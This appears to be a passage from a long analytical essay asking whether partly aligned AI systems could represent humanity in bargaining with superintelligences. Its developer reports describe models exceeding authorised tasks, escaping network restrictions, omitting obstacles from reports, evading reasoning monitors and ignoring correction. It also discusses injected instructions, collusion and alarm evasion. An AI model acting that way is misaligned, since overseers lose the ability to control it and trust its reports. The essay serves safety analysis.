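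These figures depend heavily on how rare acceptable outcomes are. If the safety threshold is 0.5 on a scale that goes up to 1, and an AI pursuing an arbitrary goal would score about 0.01, then *D* is only 2.3 bits. With *p* at one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, the length of a short novel. For *D* to reach a terabyte, an AI pursuing an arbitrary goal would have to score less than one divided by two to the power of several trillion.

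Marklund and colleagues get such extreme rarity by treating an outcome as a complete record of everything the AI will observe, and by assuming that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. They acknowledge this limitation and also consider an AI that can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, arguing that the 1/*p* factor may stay just as large. But people can describe in a sentence a whole group of outcomes they would hate, so *D* could then be small. Their theorem doesn't rule out giving a representative an adequate goal. Meeting the bound wouldn't guarantee that a goal is safe either, because the bound is only a minimum.

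They also prove that an AI with a flawed goal can do some good if something limits how hard it pursues the goal. This does little to help the representation proposal, because the representative has to be able to compete with superintelligences. A weak representative may be safe, but it has the access problem.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two other remedies. The robot can leave unchanged every feature of the world that its goal doesn't mention, or the human can keep revising the goal as the world changes. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, combining the two leads to the best possible state. In a negotiation, however, other superintelligences may change the world whether or not the representative agrees, so it may be unable to leave things as they are. Revision works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for humans to react and does not obstruct them. Superintelligences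 might conclude a deal before humans could revise the representative's goal.

The best reply in defence of partial alignment is that all these results concern an AI with a fixed goal. A devoted representative would treat its goal as a guess about what its principals want. If offered (60, 0), it would notice that the deal leaves people with no say over their own affairs and ask them whether they mind. They could answer without understanding how the deal works. Instead of complete values, the representative would need reliable concern, which may be much easier to instil. But the representative has to think of the question, and a clever opponent would look for losses that neither it nor its principals would think to ask about. Limiting what the representative may agree to could reduce that risk, if the representative would still be useful.

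### Errors that cancel

Perhaps several partly aligned AIs could represent humanity together and make up for one another's mistakes. The commenter who suggested the empowerment AI also raised this idea under Drexler's proposal. Another reader had objected that even if some of the twenty superintelligences were partly aligned, they would still kill humanity and divide the universe, and he would merely like a little of what they built. The commenter thought it unrealistic that none of the twenty would care about humans, especially early on. If AGI 3 wants to preserve humans but remove their capacity for pleasure, and AGI 5 wants to preserve humans but increase that capacity, a natural compromise is to preserve humans and leave the capacity unchanged. The commenter calls this a robustness bonus, since different systems are unlikely to share the same alignment errors.

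It does work in the example of wealth and say. If humanity has two representatives, one that values only *x* and one that values only *y*, and both must sign, the first can no longer accept (60, 0) alone, because the second gets nothing it values and refuses to sign. If each insists on 50 of what it values, the deal is (50, 50), although neither has the right values.

Negotiators usually trade across issues, each giving way on what it cares less about, rather than splitting the difference on each one. So the two errors in the pleasure example might not cancel, even though they are equal and opposite. If AGI 3 felt strongly about removing pleasure and AGI 5 cared only mildly about increasing it, AGI 3 could offer AGI 5 something else it wanted, perhaps more planets, and humans would survive without pleasure. Giving each representative a veto wouldn't prevent this, since AGI 5 would agree to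 the trade.

Having several representatives helps much less if their errors are not independent. Suppose there are 1,000 things that people cannot do without, and each of three representatives has a 10% chance of overlooking any given one. If their oversights are independent, the chance that all three overlook the same thing is 0.1%, so on average one of the 1,000 goes undefended. If instead half of each representative's oversights come from a shared source, so that all three miss the same 5% of things, about 50 go undefended, and adding a fourth or a tenth representative would hardly help.

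Shared errors are likely because developers train their models on much the same text, by similar methods, with feedback from people who have similar blind spots. Yudkowsky argues in point 20 that human raters make regular, predictable mistakes, so an AI that learned perfectly from their feedback would learn the mistakes too. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation for why training on a combination of several reward models (systems that predict how people would rate an output) reduces reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score without doing what people wanted. That supports the idea that combining imperfect judges helps. But averaging can only cancel errors that differ, so if every reward model scores the same flattering answer too highly, their average will too.

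Representatives whose errors cancel out can each be less aligned, provided that the errors come from different sources and nobody can bribe the representatives one by one. Whether partly aligned systems would form a coalition at all depends on who else is bargaining.

### A chain of successors

Another way to lower the requirement is to align a weak AI and let it build the strong one. A reader of "Godzilla Strategies" objected that sensible plans start with a Tokyo policeman rather than Godzilla. The policeman is a roughly ordinary human who can reach an understanding with the mayor. He helps create a slightly more powerful policeman who does what he wants, and so on. Either the process produces a super-policeman who still does what the mayor wants, or at some stage a loyal policeman reports that the next one would really be a Godzilla and that he doesn't know how to avoid it.

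Wentworth answered by imagining a chain of 100 creatures, ranging smoothly from a policeman to Godzilla, in which each tries to keep the next in check and the mayor directs Godzilla from the far end. He thought this added a hundred more ways to fail to a plan that was already too fragile.

The arithmetic supports him if every step has to succeed. If each creature has a 99% chance of making its successor loyal, the chance that all 100 steps succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A 90% overall chance requires about 99.9% at each step. If each creature instead passes on 99% of the human values it has, the last one has about 37% of the original values, and the other side will ask for concessions on the values it lacks.

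Wentworth's reader then suggested using many chains, often interlinked, so that the plan survives individual broken links. Tokyo surely has some corrupt police officers and still functions. Whether this helps depends on how the chains connect. With three separate chains and a majority vote at the end, the chance that at least two are loyal is only about 30%. That is worse than with a single chain, because each chain is more likely to fail than not. If there are three creatures at every step and the next generation inherits the majority's loyalty, the chance of staying loyal through all 100 steps is about 97%. But if half of the failures at each step affect all three creatures at once, the chance falls to about 60%.

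Several of Wentworth's readers pointed out that engineers build reliable systems out of unreliable parts in this way, such as storage systems that recover lost data from copies. One commenter replied that these systems rest on information theory, which gives exact guarantees about how many errors a code can catch. The commenter added that using one AI to oversee another would be much more plausible with an equally solid theory of alignment, which nobody has.

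Assuming a constant 99% may also be too generous. In point 21, Yudkowsky argues that failed predictions correct an AI's mistaken beliefs, but nothing corrects its mistaken goals in the same way. If he is right, each generation gets better at building minds without matching pressure to keep its goals intact, so the later steps, which matter most, may be the least faithful. But each loyal generation is also a better alignment researcher than the one before, which could make the later steps more faithful. It is uncertain which effect is stronger, and this matters more than the number of steps.

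The most attractive part of the plan is that a policeman who cannot safely go further admits it, so the chain halts instead of possibly ending in betrayal. A halt is much better for humanity than a disloyal superintelligence, but a chain that halts halfway has not produced a representative that superintelligences would treat as an equal. Those who stop early for safety would have to hope that nobody else continues.

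### What developers reported in 2026

The strongest models of 2026, though not superintelligences, show how much progress developers have made on obedience, which is easier to test than devotion.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped a planned October release after internal tests. The model showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor did. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and communicating about its work.

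OpenAI had also reduced what it calls model laziness, the habit of giving up before a task is complete. Jain told the Wall Street Journal, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, that it is hard to keep an agent inside its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. A negotiator for humanity would have to persist against very capable opponents without ever exceeding its mandate. Its principals would also depend on it for honest reports, because they could not follow the talks themselves.

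Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a separate incident with an internal research model. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to train offline got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. That was fast enough for this incident, but superintelligences might finish negotiating sooner. Mint also reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulation, tampering with software that others depend on.

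OpenAI's later models brought no clear improvement. The blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card, in which the company reports that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but good results are weaker evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere if it recognises tests.

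Anthropic's overall assessments are more reassuring. It put the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 at "very low but not negligible", and thezvi, reviewing the system card for a much newer model in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the company that misalignment risk is still low. The detailed findings are less reassuring. Anthropic selected five examples of how Claude Opus 4.8 fell short of human researchers and labelled three of them "Ignored correction". In the *Claude Fable 5* system card, it wrote that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to further a user's goals.

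In most of these failures, the models seem to have overreached on the user's behalf, pursuing the assigned task while neglecting limits the user also cared about. This is a small-scale version of the omitted-goal problem. None of the developers' statements gives a failure rate that could replace the 99% in the chain of successors, and the tests covered software and office work, with no superintelligent opponent looking for weaknesses.

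According to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned by a significant margin but also said that it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released. It took misaligned actions less often, but its greater abilities meant that each one could do more harm. If a new model misbehaves a tenth as often as the old one but does twenty times the damage each time, the expected harm doubles.

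## Whether a limited representative role needs less alignment

The harm an AI can do also depends on how much its job lets it do. A bank can survive employing a dishonest cashier for years if he never has access to the vault. A supporter of representation can therefore agree that nobody should trust an imperfectly aligned AI with control of the world, and still want one to represent humanity in a more limited role. If that role needs less alignment, such a representative might exist well before an aligned superintelligence does, and the requirement premise would not apply to it.

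The roles differ in how much the AI decides by itself. An adviser only explains to people what the other systems are offering. A checker looks for traps in what those systems propose. A negotiator bargains, but its deals bind nobody until humans approve them. A delegate signs agreements itself, within limits that humans set beforehand. A trustee signs whatever agreements it thinks are best for humans.

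### Advisers and checkers

An adviser with no power to sign treaties can still do harm, because people will know the proposals only as it describes them. It also needs nearly the abilities of a negotiator, since it must understand proposals that its principals can't. Suppose the other superintelligences offer humanity a choice between two treaties, one of them full of loopholes. If the adviser calls that treaty sound, it has in effect made the choice, whoever signs. It could do this without saying anything false, by leaving out one clause or playing down a likely danger.

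Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* gives a reason to worry about talk in particular. Point 36 argues that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a human at something as simple as noughts and crosses, but that human minds are complicated and poorly understood, so we should expect it to defeat us there by methods we wouldn't understand even after seeing them. An AI adviser without the power to sign agreements could still influence people by talking to them.

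People could question several advisers separately and compare their answers, or look at how an adviser's forecasts about earlier offers turned out. These checks would expose a careless adviser, but they would do less against one that was honest about small offers so that people would believe it about a large one.

An AI that only checks a treaty for traps needs less loyalty, at least when it finds one. If it reports that a clause would let another system cut off the electricity to every hospital, people can reread the clause with that in mind, and the checker's motives hardly matter. But nobody can confirm a report that the treaty contains no traps without searching the whole treaty. People therefore have to trust the checker when it gives that report, which is the one they want before signing.

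Cold Takes suggests a way to get more accusations, using computer security as the example. An AI with its own aims might notice a software weakness and not report it, in case the weakness proves useful later. To prevent this, developers could train several AIs whose only reward comes from finding and patching weaknesses, and grade them so that each does even moderately well only by finding something the others missed. An AI that keeps quiet then loses nearly all its reward, and it can't be confident that the others will keep quiet too. Cold Takes is less sure about disputes that humans have to referee. It imagines an eight-year-old who has asked one adult to watch another for deceit. The watcher says the other adult is lying, and the other adult denies it. The child may be able to tell who is right if the dispute depends on a basic fact she can look up, but Cold Takes calls the general case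 "genuinely uncertain".

Drexler thinks people can organise checkers so that they don't collude. Besides variety and restricted communication, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists conditions such as opposed goals, one-off decisions, little knowledge of the wider situation, and a set-up in which a plot fails unless everyone joins it. He expects designers to want most of this anyway, because rival proposers and critics also give better answers.

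In the nanosystem story, adding checkers reduces the reward humans must offer to break the plot. Humans had to offer 45% of the universe to a single checker that was 90% sure of getting half for its silence. If nine checkers must all stay silent, an equal division gives each party a tenth, worth 9% at the same odds, so a reward slightly above 9% for whoever speaks up would be enough. This works only if the checkers differ from one another and believe that humans will deliver the reward. Nine copies of one model with one goal amount to a single checker, and the required reward goes back to 45%. Drexler himself says that designers must sometimes treat copies as a single source of information.

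Yudkowsky objected in 2022 that the systems would cooperate anyway. Drexler replied that he had claimed only that some arrangements prevent collusion, and that dismissing them requires something like a theorem, not general remarks about clever entities. His logic is right, but people about to sign a treaty need to know that the arrangement they actually built is one that prevents collusion.

### When humans must approve the deal

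If an AI negotiator needs human approval, it can't commit people to a bad deal on its own, so its loyalty seems to matter less. But approval protects people very little if they can't judge the deal, and if they can, they hardly seem to need an AI to make it for them.

The difficulty is real, but judging a deal and getting one are different skills. Members of a trade union can read an offer of 4% this year and 3% next year and vote on it, though few of them could have negotiated it. A negotiation over thirty yes-or-no issues has about a billion possible outcomes (2^30). The negotiator has to find one that every party will accept, while the voters read a single list of thirty answers. Christiano sees the same asymmetry in research, where he thinks checking work is usually much easier than producing it.

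In point 30 of his list, Yudkowsky denies that the asymmetry helps when the stakes are highest. If people could already carry out a plan to save the world, they wouldn't need an AI for it. Any plan worth asking for therefore relies on something the AI has worked out and people haven't, so they can't use their own knowledge to predict all its effects. He concludes that no decisive output is "humanly checkable". He argues that if people can foresee every effect of an AI's plans, the AI is much weaker than they are in that field, because they couldn't be sure of doing so even with a human as clever as themselves who was trying to fool them.

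That last remark exposes a weakness in Christiano's answer. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he appeals to practical experience of research and development, where a bad proposal is usually an honest mistake. A disloyal negotiator would make bad proposals deliberately. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to build a trap into a treaty and human reviewers would notice 950 of them. If traps got in by accident, the reviewers would catch 95%. A negotiator that knew its reviewers well would use one of the other 50, and they would catch nothing. Testing the reviewers on random mistakes would not reveal this, because they would score 95% in both cases.

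Yudkowsky's argument applies better to a nanosystem than to a treaty. A treaty can state its results in ordinary terms, for example that no other system may place a machine within a million kilometres of the Earth. People can understand this without knowing how the other systems will run the rest of the universe, and they can watch for violations through telescopes. They still can't judge whether the others will keep the promise once they are strong enough to break it. Dividing the agreement into a hundred small exchanges would help, since humans could stop as soon as somebody cheated, but the other systems might comply until humans had nothing left to withhold.

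Human approval therefore seems useful when an agreement's terms are plain and compliance is visible, and of little use otherwise. No one knows how much of a bargain among superintelligences would meet those conditions.

Even voters with perfect judgement could approve a poor deal, because they vote only on the deal in front of them. Suppose having no agreement is worth 5 and a loyal negotiator could have got a deal worth 60. A disloyal negotiator that wants to please the other side can bring back a deal worth 6. Voters who understand every clause will approve it, since 6 is better than 5, and they won't know that 60 was available because they weren't in the talks. Approval protects people only against deals that are worse than no deal, and having no deal may be close to the worst outcome if the superintelligences would otherwise leave humanity out.

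Approval also has a drawback when the AI is good at its job and has no reason to cheat. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a bargaining game in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips with private values. The players took turns proposing trades, such as seven red chips for three green ones, which the other two could accept or decline. Every player could use a language model that plays this game better than people do, which came in three versions. An Advisor suggested a trade, which the player could use, change or ignore. A Coach commented on the player's own idea. A Delegate made the move itself.

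Players liked the Advisor best (44%, against 19% for the Delegate), but groups made significantly larger total gains only when they had access to the Delegate. Although the model's proposals created more value than human ones in every version, players with an Advisor or a Coach changed or ignored them and drifted back towards the trades people make unaided. An Advisor whose suggestions need a player's consent is close to a negotiator whose deals need approval, so in this game requiring approval lost much of the value the AI could have added. None of the assistants was disloyal, so the experiment measured the gains lost to approval but not the protection it might give against a disloyal one.

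Surprisingly, the Delegate also helped people who weren't using it. Players who made their own moves gained 21.6% more when someone else in the game used it, while the evidence that it helped its own user was only suggestive. That result might disappoint someone who had hired an advocate, though it would please a group of friends.

### Delegates and trustees

People can't approve each deal if there are too many. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of AI agents bargaining in supply chains, notes that a firm can use an agent to bargain with suppliers it couldn't afford to deal with one by one, which multiplies both gains and systematic errors across transactions. Superintelligences might make thousands of small agreements in the time a parliament needs to read one. People would then have to set the rules beforehand and let the representative act.

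Political theorists have argued for centuries about a similar choice, whether a member of parliament should vote as constituents instruct, like a delegate, or use independent judgement, like a trustee. Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), thought that neither extreme amounts to representation, because somebody who only passes on instructions isn't really acting, and somebody who constantly goes against people's wishes without good reason isn't acting for them. On her view, representatives use their own judgement in people's interest, but must remain responsive and explain themselves when they depart from what people want.

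An AI delegate has to understand its limits as its principals meant them, notice when an offer falls outside them, and stop. It could fail by crossing a limit, by revealing it to the other side, or by giving away something the limits never mention, as negotiators do with any goal they undervalue. People could check its work more easily than a negotiator's, because checking whether a price is below 500 takes much less understanding than judging whether it is a good price.

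Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested whether language models keep to limits as simple as that. One model bought a product for a user with a fixed budget, and another sold it, knowing the wholesale cost. The products were real cars, electronic devices and homes, and nine models played both parts against one another. Budgets ranged from 120% of the retail price down to 80% of the wholesale cost. Buyers were told to accept only deals within the budget, and sellers to refuse any price below cost.

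Most of the models kept to their limits most of the time. GPT-4o-mini went over budget in 0.36% of cases, and the smallest Qwen model did so in 11.76%. Sales below cost ranged from 0.31% to 7.91%. No buyer overspent when the budget covered the retail price, so overspending happened only where obeying might have meant walking away without a deal. Skill at bargaining didn't guarantee obedience. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest negotiator overall but went over budget in 2.73% of cases, more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini.

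Models also lost money without breaking any limit. Some buyers told the seller their budget early, although their instructions were to reveal it only if necessary. The seller then raised its price to match, and the buyer paid more than the retail price. Buyers with large budgets bargained less hard than buyers with small ones. When a weak model bought from a strong one, it paid about 2% more than a strong buyer would have, and weak sellers facing a strong buyer earned 9.5% less on average. None of these chatbots was anywhere near superintelligent. The gap between a modest representative and a superintelligence would presumably be far wider, and the representative could incur all of the resulting losses without breaking its limits.

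Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, based a harder test on agency law, the law about people who act for others. The AI negotiates for a simulated person over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. It may accept some terms by itself, must ask before accepting others, and must never accept anything worse than a stated limit. In 30% of the situations, the person tightens the limit partway through. If the AI reveals the limit, the other side, which follows a script, offers exactly that and refuses to move.

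Across 17 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), 48% of the agreements breached at least one duty to the person. The AI revealed the person's limit in 2% to 80% of the negotiations, depending on the model. When the other side slipped an instruction into a message, such as telling the AI to accept, the models obeyed 5% to 57% of the time. Liu tested none of the leading commercial systems and switched off extended reasoning where the models offered it, so the best current models may well do better. Liu tried different prompting and a safeguard written in code on one model, and neither helped much.

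A simple program reached the right outcome without a breach in 92% of cases, while the best language model managed 75%. The program shared harmless evidence, revealed nothing sensitive, challenged offers that the other side called final, and asked before accepting anything in the range that required permission. Its success by following rules, without any goals, is good evidence for the reply that a small job needs less alignment. However, Liu wrote the rules knowing how the test generates its situations, and nobody could do that for a negotiation among superintelligences.

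The same program also shows that a limit guarantees little. Liu added one sentence that stated the program's limit, and every agreement then ended exactly at that limit. The program's share of the available gains fell from 0.70 to zero, though it never accepted anything the person had forbidden. Superintelligences that could inspect a delegate would not need the sentence, since they could find the limit by reading its code.

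A visible limit can be an advantage too. If the others see that the delegate cannot accept less than 50, they know that insisting on 40 is pointless. People could therefore set the limit at what they hope to get instead of the worst they would tolerate. But they would have to know how much the others are willing to give, because a limit set even slightly too high would leave them with no deal. They would probably have to get that information from an adviser, and they may have no better reason to trust the adviser than the delegate.

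A trustee can respond to offers that nobody foresaw, and it has no limit for others to learn. But because it has no limit, people have nothing to check before it acts. They can judge it only by its results, which may be irreversible by then, and its explanations, which they may not be able to follow. Pitkin's requirement that representatives explain themselves assumes that constituents can understand the explanations. A trustee for humanity therefore needs everything that the requirement premise demands.

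### Small jobs that need dangerous abilities

An AI in a smaller role has less authority but needs much the same abilities. An adviser, like a trustee, has to work out what the other superintelligences want, when they are bluffing and what they have left unsaid.

In his exchange with Drexler, Yudkowsky argued that such a system is a bad one to build first. He would rather build a single AI that thinks about nanotechnology and one use of it, and never about AI design, its programmers or any other minds. An alarm would monitor its reasoning. If the AI began to think about minds at all, the researchers would know that their basic assumptions had failed, and they should abandon that line of research. If they instead deleted the suspicious train of thought and carried on, Yudkowsky says, the twentieth one would get past the alarm. An alarm that caught 95% of them would catch twenty in a row only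 about 36% of the time.

Yudkowsky was comparing an engineering-only AI with Drexler's plan for AIs that watch one another for deception. An alarm for thinking about other minds would be useless in Drexler's plan, because those AIs would think adversarially about other minds all the time. Yudkowsky expected both plans to fail, but thought the engineering-only AI gave people a better chance. His argument applies even more clearly to a representative, which would set off the alarm as soon as it started work.

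One reader of the exchange asked how Yudkowsky could know that a technology powerful enough to matter can be designed without thinking about minds. If it can't, the safer starting point doesn't exist. Some of the checking could still meet his standard, because an AI that tests a blueprint for structural faults, or counts the machines near the Earth to see whether a treaty is holding, needs to know a lot about engineering and almost nothing about deception. These may be the best cases of a small job that needs less alignment, but an AI that only counts machines isn't representing anyone.

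### What limited systems could do first

Yudkowsky accepted that developers might be able to prevent fairly weak AIs from cooperating with one another, but asked how anyone would use those systems to keep stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. An adviser that is safe because it is weak has the same problem, since it may soon be advising people about offers it can't understand.

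Drexler agreed that this was the key question and thought he had an answer. He argued that systems Yudkowsky would call weak can still be excellent at tasks with a fixed budget and deadline, such as designing equipment, planning strategy, and running exercises in which one team attacks a defence and another repairs it. People could use them to develop and build the physical basis of a world that is hard to attack. The defenders would move first, and could gather as many resources as they liked and restrict what later attackers could get. Stronger systems could then plan freely, "but with limited effect".

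*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* describes how Drexler would organise this work. Competing AIs would propose plans, and humans would choose among them with the help of other AIs that compete to point out problems. Specialised agents would carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while separate systems monitored the results and reported to people. Drexler thinks none of this requires an aligned superintelligence, and that having one wouldn't be enough, because somebody incompetent or malicious could always build a dangerous system. He would therefore reject the requirement premise, though the humans choosing the plans would still have to judge between advisers, like the eight-year-old.

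The plan depends on timing. Another reader doubted that anyone could find such specialised systems before less careful researchers built something general and integrated, unless they spent perhaps a hundred times as much. The reader compared this to designing an organism from scratch while rivals breed livestock. Someone else objected that Yudkowsky's picture of rapid nanotechnology leaves out all the intermediate experiments and the huge amount of physical labour. The same objection applies to defences that people would need to build within months. Drexler says that some extraordinarily capable technologies could be ready quite rapidly, but gives no schedule.

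If he is right, the limited roles also become more attractive, because with strong defences humanity would lose less by refusing a deal. Suppose having no agreement is now worth 50 to humanity instead of 5. A disloyal negotiator has to bring back something better than 50 to win approval, and a delegate's limit can start at 50. People could then risk employing a representative they only half trusted. But most of their safety would come from the defences, and even a perfectly loyal negotiator could only raise the 50 to 60.

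## Whether some AI systems could be aligned while others are not

A supporter of representation can accept that only a fully aligned superintelligence could represent humanity, and still argue that humanity might need representation after building one. If some powerful systems were aligned and others were not, an aligned system could represent humanity to the misaligned ones that might threaten it. This would require developers to align some systems and fail to align others at about the same time. The likelihood of that depends less on how hard alignment is than on whether attempts to align different systems tend to succeed or fail together.

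### Twenty systems with a 10% chance each

Suppose that each of twenty superintelligences has a 10% chance of being aligned. If the chances are independent, the probability that none is aligned is 0.9^20, or about 12%, and the probability that all are aligned is 0.1^20, which is negligible. The probability that some are aligned and others are not is therefore about 88%.

Suppose instead that one shared cause determines the outcome for all twenty systems, such as whether the training method everybody uses works. Then there is a 10% chance that all twenty are aligned, a 90% chance that none is, and no chance of a mixed world. If independence and a shared cause are equally likely, the chance of a mixed world is about 44%.

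People who give alignment a 10% chance often don't say whether they mean that each AI separately has that chance or that all AIs will be aligned or misaligned together. In one online discussion, somebody proposed creating many different AGIs at once so that at least a few would turn out aligned. A commenter replied that a 10% chance of alignment usually means that either all the AIs will be aligned or none will. On this reading, the 10% describes our uncertainty about whether a kind of training produces aligned systems at all, and if it doesn't, using it to create more systems won't produce an aligned one.

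The critic and the supporter disagree about the safety premise, which concerns only worlds that already have an aligned system. The value formula uses the chance of a hostile coalition given an aligned peer. At even odds between independence and a shared cause, the chance of at least one aligned system is about 49%, and the chance that aligned and misaligned systems both exist is about 44%. The relevant figure is the ratio of the two, which means a misaligned system is present in about 90% of worlds with an aligned one. The ratio is this high because twenty separate chances produce at least one success far more often than a single shared chance does, so most worlds with an aligned system are ones where the chances were separate.

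Intermediate cases also favour the supporter. Suppose all twenty systems share a hidden success rate that averages 10%, and each succeeds or fails separately at that rate. The outcomes are close to independent if the hidden rate hardly varies, and close to having a single shared cause if it is nearly always 0% or 100%. In the table, the hidden rate follows a beta distribution, a standard curve for uncertain probabilities.

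| Correlation between any two systems | Chance of a mixed world | Chance of a misaligned system, given an aligned one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 67% | nearly 100% |
| 0.3 | 44% | nearly 100% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 47% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

The outcomes therefore have to match almost perfectly before the existence of an aligned system makes misaligned ones unlikely, so a critic can't rely on their being somewhat correlated. However, the last column includes worlds with nineteen aligned systems and only one misaligned system, which can't form a coalition by itself. The column also doesn't show what the aligned systems could do about the misaligned ones.

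### Why the outcomes might match

Twenty AI systems may not succeed or fail at alignment independently. If they are copies of five models, and the five models succeed or fail independently, the chance that some systems are aligned while others are not falls from 88% to 41%. With two models it is 18%, and with one it is zero.

In *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, alignment researcher Evan Hubinger expects something close to the one-model case during takeoff, the period in which AIs go from roughly human abilities to far greater ones. Most of his reasons are economic. Training an advanced system costs far more than running it, so whoever trains the first one can run many copies and adapt them to different jobs. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to pay for access than to train their own.

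Some actors, such as a government that doesn't want to depend on a rival country's AI, will still want their own system. Hubinger expects them to copy the first system closely, because a training run is too expensive to risk on a new approach. Each system will then help to build the next and pass on similar alignment properties. By the time smaller and more reckless groups can afford to build something like the first system, the leaders will be far ahead of them.

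Copying a proven design can make sense for each developer but leave everyone worse off if many do it. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that something similar can happen when organisations use scoring rules to make decisions, as lenders do with credit scores. Sharing one rule can look best to each organisation but leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, because the organisations all make the same mistakes.

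Hubinger concludes that people with aligned AIs should never have to bargain with a misaligned AI, because aligned and misaligned AIs would not exist at the same time. This is nearly the same as the critic's safety premise, although Hubinger was not discussing representatives.

One reader objected that Hubinger moves too quickly from similar algorithms to similar alignment. The reader expected alignment to depend heavily on fine-tuning, the further training on chosen examples that adapts a general model to particular jobs. Hubinger answered that fine-tuning matters only up to a point. Once a system is general enough to do all the jobs, he argued, further training only determines which job it does. The system is either really trying to do the jobs people give it or cares about something else, and he doesn't expect the choice of job to change that.

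The reader also expected AIs to end up similarly aligned, though for a much more hopeful reason than Hubinger's: people would work to make all of them safe. That would make worlds with both aligned and misaligned AIs rare. If people succeeded, nobody would need a representative to deal with a hostile coalition.

Participants also disagreed about what misaligned systems would want. One thought failed training would probably produce random goals, so two misaligned AIs would seldom share a goal. Hubinger expected the goals to look random to us but to differ little between training runs, because training tends to produce the same simple substitutes for what people wanted. If he is right, misaligned systems could more easily form a coalition. The reader who had raised fine-tuning pointed out that similar minds can still fail to cooperate, as humans often do. Even identical systems can come into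 conflict if each wants something for itself.

### Why the outcomes might differ

Even if alignment depends on a single discovery, some AI systems could be aligned while others are not, because some developers might not use it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody finds a way to align superintelligences, and that only half of the developers would adopt it. There is then a 10% chance of a mix of aligned and misaligned systems, and no chance that all of them are aligned.

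Some developers might decline to use the method because it makes training more expensive or the system less capable. A company that is behind would be most tempted to decline, since it has the most to lose from slowing down and may tell itself that the leaders will take care of safety. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra instead of releasing it as planned, and a rival with lower standards might have released a similar model.

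Others might never learn the method, because its discoverers kept it secret to protect their lead or published the idea without the details needed to make it work. Hubinger's argument assumes that competitors can see which design worked, but they can see only that a rival's model is capable, not whether it is loyal. They may therefore copy what made it capable and leave out what made it safe, or copy a design that only seemed safe. One participant in the discussion suggested that the similarity of the systems depends on whether developers think they have solved alignment. Two rival armies that both thought they had solved it might build similar AI generals that were both secretly planning to betray them.

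Even a single aligned model could lead to a world with both aligned and misaligned systems. Another participant asked Hubinger whether people might fine-tune an aligned system into a misaligned one. If they can, so could a thief who steals the model, or anyone who downloads a model that its developer has released openly. Hubinger's point about reckless groups coming too late assumes that they have to build their own system, but a thief would start level with the leading developers, at least until those developers train something better.

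Alignment could also vary by generation, since aligning new systems does not fix misaligned copies of older ones that are still running. Aligned and misaligned systems could therefore coexist even if, at each stage, all developers had used the same method.

### How far today's models differ

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that models from different companies make similar mistakes. It compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers had become known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests that overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar network designs may be responsible.

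Those correlations overstate how much the models have in common, because every model's error contains the same outcome. Suppose half of the events happened, and two people independently chose their forecasts at random between 0% and 100%. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.75. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that models agree "too much" only in comparison with some baseline. Its experiments show that the conclusion can change drastically depending on the baseline and the models being compared.

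Measured rates of harmful behaviour differ widely between models. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) tested AI agents in scenarios where loyalty or self-preservation might lead them to do harm. Misbehaviour rates ranged from 22% to 98%, depending on the model. Some families of models showed opposite tendencies in the two kinds of scenario, which the paper tentatively attributes to differences in training. Reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Qwen models used strategic deception less than the standard versions, but they misbehaved openly in about 80% of cases.

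Models from one company can also differ. *VirtualCrime* (2026) had models act as criminals in a simulated world and measured how often they did excessive harm. The rate was 18.3% for one model and 5.0% for another, and two Claude models differed widely. When the researchers questioned those two afterwards under stronger framing, both often refused to answer, so someone choosing a representative by interview might not have been able to tell them apart.

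In the same month as the attack on Hugging Face, AI agents went beyond the limits set by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in 10 of 122 test runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the tests covered seven models, so the other five stayed within the limits in all 44 of their runs. AISI traced most of the violations to one sustained line of activity by one agent, so the nine Mythos runs shouldn't count as nine independent violations.

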